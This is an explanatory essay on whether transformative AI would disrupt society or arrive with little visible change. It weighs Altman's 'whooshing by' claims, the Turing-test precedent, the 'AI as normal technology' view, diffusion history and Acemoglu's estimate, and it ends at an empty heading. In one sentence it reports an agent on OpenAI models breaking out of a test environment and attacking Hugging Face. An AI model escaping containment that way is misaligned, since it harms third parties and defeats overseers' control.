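# Would transformative AI disrupt society or pass with little visible change? The views, the evidence and the Turing-test precedent

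## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game that tests whether a computer, answering typed questions, can pass for a human. This became known as the Turing test, and for decades it was the best-known goal in artificial intelligence (AI). In the 2020s, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became so fluent that many people considered the goal reached, yet many of them remember no change at the time. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that the popular version of the test "went whooshing by" and that it seemed a little strange "how much daily life just kept going".

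That is an impression from inside the company that makes ChatGPT, not a measurement, but others share it, and it has become part of an argument about the future. If machines could pass such a famous test with so little public reaction, far more capable AI might also arrive without much visible change. However, the muted reaction may have been due to something specific to the Turing test, and more capable systems may cause large, obvious disruption to work, institutions, politics or security.

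How people should prepare depends on the answer. OpenAI thinks that if AI is a "normal technology", spreading as the printing press and the internet did, society will have a chance to adapt, conventional policy should work, and today's systems need little regulation beyond what already exists. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) develops and spreads faster than any earlier technology, OpenAI does not expect typical regulation to achieve much, and thinks developers would have to work closely with government agencies in several countries. Governments have to plan before they know which it will be. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to plan for a range of futures and to decide in advance which signs would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system finishing a software project of several weeks on its own. Language models drafted most of their RAND report,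 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and the human authors checked it.

Firms have to decide whether to reorganise now around tools that may soon do much of the work, or wait until the products are shown to work. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan advise them against rushing to adopt half-baked products. Households face similar decisions. In *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, describes a friend who was deciding whether to leave finance for an AI laboratory and wondered whether AI would be revolutionary or "just a normal technology like the internet or phones". People who choose a degree course or take out a thirty-year mortgage against a salary are also betting on the answer, usually without putting it that way.

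### The Turing test

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Researchers now often use a simpler version, the three-party test, in which the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and must say which is the human.

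Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. In the same passage he predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Both forecasts are about a game and the way people talk, not jobs, prices or elections. Anyone who expected a machine that passed the test to cause upheaval in those areas was going beyond what Turing had predicted.

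Researchers disagree about whether any machine has passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) report that questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was given a persona prompt (instructions that tell a language model what kind of person to pretend to be). Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), who set out to follow Turing's own instructions in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, say it is premature to claim that a machine has passed.

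### Capability and effect

A milestone is a capability that people name in advance as a sign that AI has reached an important level. Passing the Turing test is one example, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) now gets most of the attention. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. This definition concerns what a system can do, whether or not anybody uses it.

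There is no agreed test for AGI, and no agreed definition either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can qualify as AGI under one definition and fail under another. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels puts the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". The level that matches what most people had meant by AGI is higher, and according to the same paper, no public system had reached it by mid-2026. Yet *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, for the view that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI, and Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already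 "whooshed by"* reports a similar suggestion from the head of OpenAI.

Sun relays a press report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. That threshold measures sales as much as intelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan object that OpenAI's older definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", describes the state of the world rather than the system itself. Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends in part on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test of the system alone could settle the question.

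LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that the term refers to effects on humanity, whereas AGI refers to capabilities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as AI that sets off a change in civilisation at least as great as that brought by farming or industrialisation. He deliberately left out many questions about the machine itself. A system that lacked most human abilities could still qualify if, for example, it sped up science enough or gave governments a dramatic new power of surveillance.

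The size of the intended effect is easy to underrate because speakers at business conferences have announced several more industrial revolutions since the first. Open Philanthropy found that most newcomers misread the definition, so it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the change around the Black Death or the two world wars. It is less clear how anyone would recognise a change that large while living through it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), consider it far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice.

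### The trap in the wording

The question is often put as whether transformative AI would leave society much as it was. By Karnofsky's short definition the answer must be no, because an AI that did so would not be transformative. Someone who expects AI to arrive quietly and someone who expects an upheaval can both accept that answer and still disagree about what will happen.

Because the short definition left a lot to judgement, Karnofsky also gave a longer one. Under it, AI also counts as transformative if it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its total wages. This test concerns only capability, so AI could meet it even if employers left most of those systems switched off. Karnofsky thought that such AI would quite likely bring about the transition described in the short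 definition, but he noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

The question is whether effects on the scale of the industrial revolution will follow once AI reaches some stated capability, how fast they will follow, and whether people will notice. Many AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between capability and effects. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. The wording of such questions can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, so neither date deserves much trust, but a difference of 69 years is harder to explain by wording alone.

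Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households after its invention, fills most of the gap. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. Bottlenecks can hold the process back. A bottleneck is an unautomated task that limits the overall gain from automating other tasks. Software may draft a court filing in a minute, but the client still has to wait if the next free hearing is in nine months.

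### Noticed, large, visible

People who say that the Turing test "changed nothing" may mean that nobody marked the moment, that it had little effect, or that it had large effects they cannot see. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

A milestone is noticed if people recognise at the time that a machine has reached it. The AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, makes this less likely. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the habit its best-known formulation around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but in his *CV* he corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." His version is aimed at people who define humanity by its intelligence and so must find another name for anything clever that a machine or an animal does. People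 stopped counting chess and reading printed text as intelligence once machines could do them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, Altman believes that "a lot of people" ten years earlier would have taken GPT-4 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), whereas now they see a nice little chatbot. He thinks it is good that the goalposts keep moving, because that makes OpenAI work harder. The habit is not always vanity, since a machine's success sometimes shows that a task needed less general intelligence than people had supposed, and then they are right to stop counting it.

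Effects are large if work, institutions, politics or security end up very different from what they would otherwise have been. Social disruption is change faster than people and institutions can adjust to without serious loss, so effects can be large without being disruptive. For example, a trade that shrinks over forty years as its members retire changes the economy but ruins few families, while the same decline in three years would be disastrous for its workers.

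Effects are visible if ordinary people notice them in their own lives or if they show up in public statistics. Visibility depends on when one looks, and these two measures can disagree. Kapoor and Narayanan say the internet barely affected gross domestic product, the standard measure of an economy's output, but when Sun's friend classed the internet and phones as merely normal, Sun reflected that they had seemed like big deals to her.

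Everyday cases show that the three do not always occur together. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the milestone made news around the world but had little effect on how most people lived. When the only factory in a town shuts, everyone there knows the date, and the effects are large and easy to see. Kapoor and Narayanan give the atomic bomb as the technological counterpart, since its explosion was unmistakable and its consequences began at once. The move from cash to cards had no such date. Few shoppers could name the week in which they stopped carrying coins, though anyone who compares a high street with a photograph from thirty years ago can see the difference.

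The remaining combination, serious disruption with little visible change, is difficult to recognise. A pipe leaking behind a bathroom wall, for example, can do serious damage for months before a stain appears. Open Philanthropy similarly suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. Someone who accurately reported little change that year would have badly misjudged what was under way.

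### Four expectations

Views on how advanced AI will affect society fall roughly into four groups. Some people expect it to arrive with little visible change to everyday life. Others expect it to change society a good deal, but over decades, as electricity and computing did. A third group expects large and rapid disruption, with AI changing work, politics or security faster than people can adjust. A fourth thinks the deepest changes may build up before most people recognise them.

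## The view that advanced AI will arrive with little visible change

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will arrive with little visible change. He has argued for it in interviews and essays since 2024, often using the Turing test as an example, and his claims have changed over that time.

### Altman's statements from 2024 to 2026

In late 2024 Altman told the podcast 20VC he expected that in five years there would be an "unbelievably rapid rate of improvement" in technology and people would remark that "the AGI moment came and went". He thought this would affect society "surprisingly little", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*, and compared it to the Turing test. Five years earlier, he said, people would have denied that computers were going to pass the test, but in his view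 computers then passed it and society carried on. He did expect radical change in the long term, though the article's headline leaves that out.

He published two essays on the subject in 2025. In *Three Observations*, from early that year, he wrote that "Life will go on mostly the same in the short run". McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, quotes that line alongside the fuller *The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman posted on 10 June. In that essay, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence, but that so far this is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expects discoveries by 2035 that are hard to imagine now, and suggests that humanity might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next.

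He thinks living through this will probably feel "impressive but manageable", because exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The mathematics supports this description. When a quantity doubles every year, next year's gain always looks huge beside everything so far, and the gains of a few years ago look trivial. The curve has no sudden bend, so no particular day stands out as astonishing to the people living through it.

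In the autumn of 2025 Altman told the venture capital firm a16z that "AGI will come, it will go whooshing by". He said it would not be the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes unpredictable, and that people and societies are far more adaptable than anyone thinks. Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready* also quotes him as expecting "some bad stuff to happen" and warning that the lack of a giant disaster so far does not mean one will never happen.

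OpenAI endorsed this view as a company on 6 November. It wrote that "not much about the world changed" after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, though people got "some great new products". It expected day-to-day life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant" because "the way we live has a lot of inertia". It also expected AI to keep advancing, making very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, and it described an "immense" gap between what AI could already do and how most people were using it.

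Late in 2025 Altman spoke of the forecast as having already come true. Windows Central reports that on the Big Technology Podcast he proposed that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by". He said it had not changed the world much so far but would in the long run. He suggested moving on to superintelligence, which he would define as a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI's help.

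This only weakly confirms what he said in 2024. AGI has no agreed test, so anyone can date its arrival to a period when little happened and then cite the lack of change as evidence. People can also keep moving the date. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as proof that AGI had become a marketing term.

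Altman's other remarks are hard to reconcile. In July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity", but the previous autumn he had said that AGI would not be a singularity. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts him with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped to popularise the word and used it to mean an unmistakable break. Altman's singularity begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so each new capability could count as another sign that it has begun.

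A month later Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had been wrong about how quickly AI would cause disruption. CTech quotes him as having expected "much more disruption" very soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, with software businesses "up for grabs right away". Instead, he said, people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He said this inertia would make the transition "smoother and slower" and meant that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) quotes him calling it "probably a good feature of human society". He did not say how far off the timelines are or which of OpenAI's forecasts he considers wrong, as The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*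 notes.

By Amazon's re:Invent conference in late 2026, he was again stressing speed. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports his prediction that people's expectations of what AI can do will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. This forecast about capability is compatible with either a calm or a turbulent 2027.

### Karpathy and the 2 per cent

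Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, has a similar expectation, based on economic statistics. He thinks AGI is at least a decade away (Fortune, 2025). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had looked for signs of AI in gross domestic product (GDP) and found none. He could not find computers or mobile phones in GDP either, though he regards both as transformative. He argues that such technologies improve and spread gradually, so their effects average out into the existing growth curve. The early iPhone, for example, had no App Store and few of its later features. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with growth staying at about 2 per cent a year.

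Patel expects economic growth to rise sharply and mentioned 20 per cent a year. At that rate an economy doubles in under four years, compared with about 35 years at 2 per cent. He argues that true AGI would itself be labour, as if billions of capable people had arrived who could start companies and work out for themselves where they were useful. Karpathy replied that computers were labour too, since they took over information processing that people used to do, yet growth did not change. He accused Patel of presupposing a sudden jump without historical precedent.

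Patel cited the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. By his figures, it raised growth from 0.2 to 2 per cent a year. He added that nobody looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found one key invention that caused the increase. If he is right, growth can rise tenfold without a decisive moment, so we cannot infer from the smoothness of Karpathy's curve how steep it will become. Karpathy was suspicious of records from before the Industrial Revolution but said he was willing to be convinced.

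In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Karpathy must choose between two claims, that an intelligence explosion has been under way for decades and will become "extremely vertical", and that growth will stay at 2 per cent. Mowshowitz answers that superintelligence would break the growth trend even if all it did was design a cheap fusion plant that people could build in reasonable time. They also disagree about how much of the economy AGI would reach if it could do only digital work. Karpathy guesses that pure knowledge work makes up 10 to 20 per cent. Mowshowitz includes the knowledge tasks inside mixed jobs, weights them for their higher value and gets about 75 per cent. Both figures are rough, but much of the dispute over growth depends on which is closer.

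### The argument step by step

Put together from OpenAI's text and Altman's interviews, the argument from the Turing test runs like this:

1. The Turing test was the most famous milestone in AI.
2. Machines passed it.
3. Daily life went on much as before.
4. The way people live has a lot of inertia, even when they have much better tools.
5. AI capability rises gradually, so no single day stands out.
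6. Therefore AGI will also pass without much visible change.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims about the past. Few people would dispute that the test is famous. OpenAI hedges the claim that machines passed it by referring to the "popular conception" of the test. Altman also hedged in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), where he recalled thinking that GPT-4 with a chat interface would be "basically a pass of the Turing test", then added "Not quite literally". The claim about daily life is an impression, which evidence could support or overturn.

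Inertia and gradual improvement have been observed over the last few years, but extending them to AGI is a forecast. Altman's account of 2022 complicates the idea that capability rises too smoothly for anyone to notice. OpenAI had GPT-4 by about August of that year. Altman worried about how it would feel to people who had seen nothing like it if the model and the chat interface came out together, so he wanted to release them separately. ChatGPT came out in late November with the weaker GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 followed in 2023. Launching with GPT-4, he said, would have produced a "mega, mega viral moment". The gradual arrival was therefore partly OpenAI's choice, and a developer in more of a hurry could choose differently.

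The conclusion rests on an analogy, with the unstated premise that AGI resembles the Turing test in whatever respects allowed the test to be passed with little visible change. One large difference is that AGI, as Karpathy defines it, can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Passing for human in a five-minute typed conversation was not a job, so a machine that could do it did not thereby replace any workers. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that employers would be slow to use AGI, as they were with chatbots. But that reply relies only on inertia, so the Turing-test analogy does not strengthen it.

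How long inertia lasts depends on its cause, and Altman gives two. One is habit. He gave Senra the example of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, whose customers kept coming for years after Netflix began mailing DVDs. Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in 2010. The other cause is that AI has not had its "iPhone moment", which Altman calls "mostly a product failure". The Next Web reports that most of what the iPhone needed already existed when Altman carried a Palm Treo in about 2003, but the product idea was missing. If AI is in the same position, the right product could end the inertia quickly, and everybody would notice.

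Inertia also slows only the changes that depend on customers or employers to act. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack did not depend on the public giving up its old software.

### Small effects or a quiet arrival

Altman seems to expect AGI to arrive quietly and have large effects later, although his phrase "surprisingly little" sounds like a claim that the effects will be small. In *The Gentle Singularity* he doubts that society will adopt a new social contract all at once, but expects that in a few decades the gradual changes "will have amounted to something big". A sympathetic commentary, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, takes the essay to suggest that the impact of superintelligence will be "big but manageable and even mundane".

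Karpathy thinks a civilisation with superintelligence in it will be "extremely foreign". He expects that the most likely outcome is a gradual loss of control and understanding, as people put automated systems everywhere and fewer people know how they work. He thinks all of this could happen while GDP grows at its usual rate.

OpenAI was also much less calm in November 2025 than its remark about daily life suggests. In the same text, it says the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways" and "the fundamental socioeconomic contract" may have to change. It calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and says nobody should deploy them without being able to control them and align them (make them reliably pursue the goals people intend). It wants research that could help the world decide whether the field should slow down.

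OpenAI also does not choose between the two schools of thought it describes, one that sees AI as a normal technology and one that expects superintelligence to spread at unprecedented speed. It discusses today's systems under the first and self-improving AI under the second. Under both, it wants a "resilience ecosystem" like the one that grew up around internet security, which includes software, standards and emergency response teams. This suggests that OpenAI is not convinced AGI would have small effects.

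### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Altman's essay leaves out what superintelligence could do. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he says he cannot understand how anyone can predict robots within a few years and superintelligence by 2035, and then picture people going on much as before with better tools. Altman's assurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes sets a very low bar, since people plausibly did all that in 10,000 BCE. New jobs replaced old ones in the past because machines were tools that still needed people, but an AI that is better at everything would also be better at the new jobs. For a while, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone at chess, but eventually the human had nothing to add.

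He dismisses the present normality as the "calm before the storm". Nobody has built superintelligence, so normal life today is poor evidence of what life with it would be like. This fairly answers anyone who reasons from today's chatbots to superintelligence. It works less well against Karpathy, who doubts that any system will soon be good at everything and expects AI to do some things, fail at others and enter society piece by piece. The two disagree about the consequences in large part because they use the same name for different machines.

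Altman also sells the technology whose effects he is forecasting. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of his statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than thoughtful attempts to discuss the future, and Gizmodo calls his talk of inertia a "camouflaged sales pitch". Mowshowitz reads the essay as saying "don't regulate me", and OpenAI's November text does combine a calm account of present systems with a request for minimal new rules on them. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing two months before Altman spoke to Senra.

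These interests are a good reason to want evidence from people who do not share them, but they do not show that the forecast is wrong. They also conflict. A forecast of little change may reassure regulators and an anxious public, but a company that needs enormous investment also gains from promising a revolution. Admitting that the whole field has been too ambitious on timelines is unlikely to attract shareholders.

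Altman's best reply to the charge that he leaves things out is that his reassurance covers only the near term. He told 20VC in 2024 that he expected radical change eventually, and he repeated the qualification when he said that AGI had already gone by. He therefore can't be accused of believing that AGI will never matter much, but the qualification also makes his forecast less comforting, because the long term he describes begins soon. If the wonders he describes arrive by 2035, the calm he promised in 2025 would last ten years at most, and someone who expects upheaval in the 2030s could agree with him about the years before then.

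Mowshowitz says much the same about Karpathy's longer timeline. Ten years to AGI, and some more for it to spread, would give people more time, which they might or might not use well, but a continuous transition "ends up in the same place". McKay, who admires Altman's essay, worries that a gentle transition could itself be dangerous, because a dramatic break can force a society to adapt, while a gradual change that turns sudden can catch it unprepared.

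## The view that AI will change society slowly, like earlier technologies

Altman blames habit and weak products for the slow response to AI, and either could change within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the delay to last for decades, because firms, laws and institutions change slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, is now the best-known case for the view that AI will change society slowly, as electricity and computing did.

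The title *AI as Normal Technology* misleads people who read no further. "Normal" covers electricity and the internet, and Narayanan (2026) said in his keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that he did not mean a hammer or a toothbrush. He expects a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. The political scientist Yascha Mounk objected, when interviewing him for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that anything as big as electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* makes a similar complaint, because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. The complaint is fair, but it concerns the label. AI that changed the world as much as industrialisation did would be transformative by Karnofsky's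 short definition, even if the change took fifty years.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of a sudden jump and the picture of AI as something like a separate species that people may be unable to control. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and do not forecast what comes after it. They suggest that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

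### From invention to everyday use

They divide the process by which AI changes society into invention, innovation (turning new methods into products), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion, which may require changes to workplaces, laws and social norms. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan gives the example of an AI code editor. Early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves, and society has adapted when highly personalised software becomes ordinary.

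Each stage has its own speed limits, so rapid invention need not mean rapid change. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. They needed more than two decades because they could not safely put many more cars on the road at each step. Progress can also be slow where safety matters less, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and developers may have to learn it again in each industry or even each firm.

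Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as crime or child mistreatment. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals shows why caution is reasonable. It was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that isn't available before a doctor suspects the condition.

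Outside such areas, people try AI quickly but change their working habits slowly. According to a survey that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

They also distrust tests as a guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying memorised information, which language models do well. Much of a lawyer's work, such as deciding how to argue a case, has no single correct answer. They argue that the Turing test had a similar flaw. Researchers assumed that a machine able to pass it would resemble a human in important ways and could automate many complex tasks. Language models can now arguably pass it but only weakly meet those expectations, so the test has lost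 its importance.

OpenAI takes the calm after AI passed the Turing test as evidence that people absorb powerful technology without much fuss. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the calm had more to do with the test, because passing it did not make a machine very useful. We could then learn little from the precedent about how people would react to a very useful machine.

It is hard to deny that a technology must become a product and find users before it can change the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) concede that their view may seem "almost tautological", and add that rival worldviews can seem just as obvious to the people who hold them. But the claim that AI will take decades to change the economy is not tautological, because it depends on AI resembling earlier technologies.

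### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to arrive without an unmistakable event or immediate effects. They argue that no level of capability has special significance, so there is nothing definite to observe, and that the economic effects would have to wait for the technology to spread. Many people expect AGI's arrival to resemble the first atomic bomb, but Kapoor and Narayanan consider nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy", a comparison that reliably leads people to wrong predictions. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it, because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate.

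To illustrate this, they imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and use software tools. This version always finds the right page and can download any program it needs. If asked to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and beats every human. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn a new skill from experience without further training, and they think it would probably fail badly at many real jobs. Its developer's announcement that it had achieved AGI would give employers no new reason to reorganise.

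Whether such a system transforms society depends on products, workplaces and rules that do not yet exist when it is released. They conclude that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. Altman's remark that AGI "whooshed by" implies that it arrived at a particular moment, but in their view there will never be such a moment.

The comparison with the bomb is weaker for security. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly but argued that its dangers were not normal. Thompson wrote that cars changed the world but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about slow diffusion had only ever applied to economic effects, and that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

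They are also relatively calm about misuse because they think society can strengthen its defences. They prefer this to restricting access to powerful models, because AI has no physical chokepoint comparable to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and rival states can match leading capabilities within months. But if dangerous capabilities spread in months while institutions take decades to adapt, the defences may come too late.

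### The dynamo and the computer

Their main historical support comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with the dynamo, or electric generator. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet David (1990) reported that in 1899 electric lighting had reached only 3 per cent of American homes, and 8 per cent of those in cities. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

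Factory buildings were a large part of the reason electricity took so long to raise productivity. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran its whole production line from one huge engine. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and connected the machines with drive belts that all turned at the same speed. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when manufacturers redesigned the layout around the flow of production. They also had to change how they supervised, hired and trained workers, who now had more autonomy, and they could learn this only by experiment. According to an online summary of David's paper *The Dynamo & the Computer*, electricity reached half of factory power in about 1920, and the productivity gains came some forty years after the first power station.

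David was trying to explain the Solow paradox, named after the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos. He was writing about twenty years after the first microprocessor, just as 1900 was about twenty years after the light bulb. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and economists gave computers much of the credit, although the boom faded after about a decade.

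Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later explained how official figures can hide such a change while it is under way. Suppose a firm takes ten people off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around new software. Statisticians count the ten employees' wages as a cost but generally do not count the new procedures as output, so the firm's measured productivity falls. Later the firm produces more with the same staff, and the figures then overstate the improvement because they left out the earlier investment. The three economists called this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs.

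The blogger Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, applies David's history to AI and warns against treating weak productivity growth as proof that the tools are overhyped. He is right, but weak growth doesn't show that a boom is coming either. Technologies that never amount to much also fail to appear in the statistics, and historians study them less often. In a longer version of his paper, David (1989) cautioned that the analogy between computers and electricity has many limitations if people take it very literally.

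### Acemoglu's estimate

The history gives a rough idea of the delay but not of how much AI will add to output. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low estimate in a paper that he first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result that connects savings on individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

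gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu put the share of tasks at about 4.6 per cent and the average saving at about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.66 per cent over ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that this is roughly 0.06 per cent a year. Nobody could distinguish a gain that small from the ordinary ups and downs of growth.

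The April 2024 draft had a slightly higher figure, 0.71 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the abstract, in which Acemoglu warned that even this could be too high, because the early evidence came from easy-to-learn tasks, while some future uses would involve tasks in which success depends on context and is hard to measure. An AI system can learn to translate from millions of correct examples, but it has much less to learn from when a manager has to decide whether to close a branch.

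Both of Acemoglu's inputs date from the first wave of chatbots. He reached 4.6 per cent by multiplying two estimates: that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and that firms would find about 23 per cent of those worth automating within ten years. The 23 per cent figure came from research on computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a system built for one purpose. Firms can now rent a general model and use it for many tasks, so the share worth automating may be higher. The cost saving came from early experiments in which using AI to help with writing and customer service cut labour costs by about 27 per cent on average. He scaled this down because labour makes up only a little over half of total costs.

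Neither experiment tested agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an entire operating system for about $917 in fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found much to criticise, including that the supposedly single prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods almost unaided. Savings on such work could be far above 27 per cent, or much lower if people have to check everything the agents produce.

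Only very large inputs produce a dramatic gain. If AI affected the full 20 per cent of tasks at the same saving, the ten-year gain would be about 2.9 per cent. For a gain of 20 per cent, or nearly 2 per cent a year, AI would have to affect about half of all tasks, with an average saving of 40 per cent. The formula is most reliable for small changes, so it is only a rough guide at that size. It also leaves out any acceleration of science, which many optimists expect to bring the largest gains.

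There is already some reason to think Acemoglu's estimate is too low. The survey that Kapoor and Narayanan use to show how little people used AI in 2024 implies a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. The top of that range is above Acemoglu's total for the decade. The comparison is loose, because the two measures of productivity differ and the calculation assumes that AI saved a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. Still, light use of early chatbots might already have matched the gain he forecast for 2034.

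Acemoglu expects small effects within ten years, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect large ones over several decades. Both could be right. But Acemoglu's forecast was about a particular generation of tools, which limits how much it supports Kapoor and Narayanan's theory.

### Whether AI could shorten the delay

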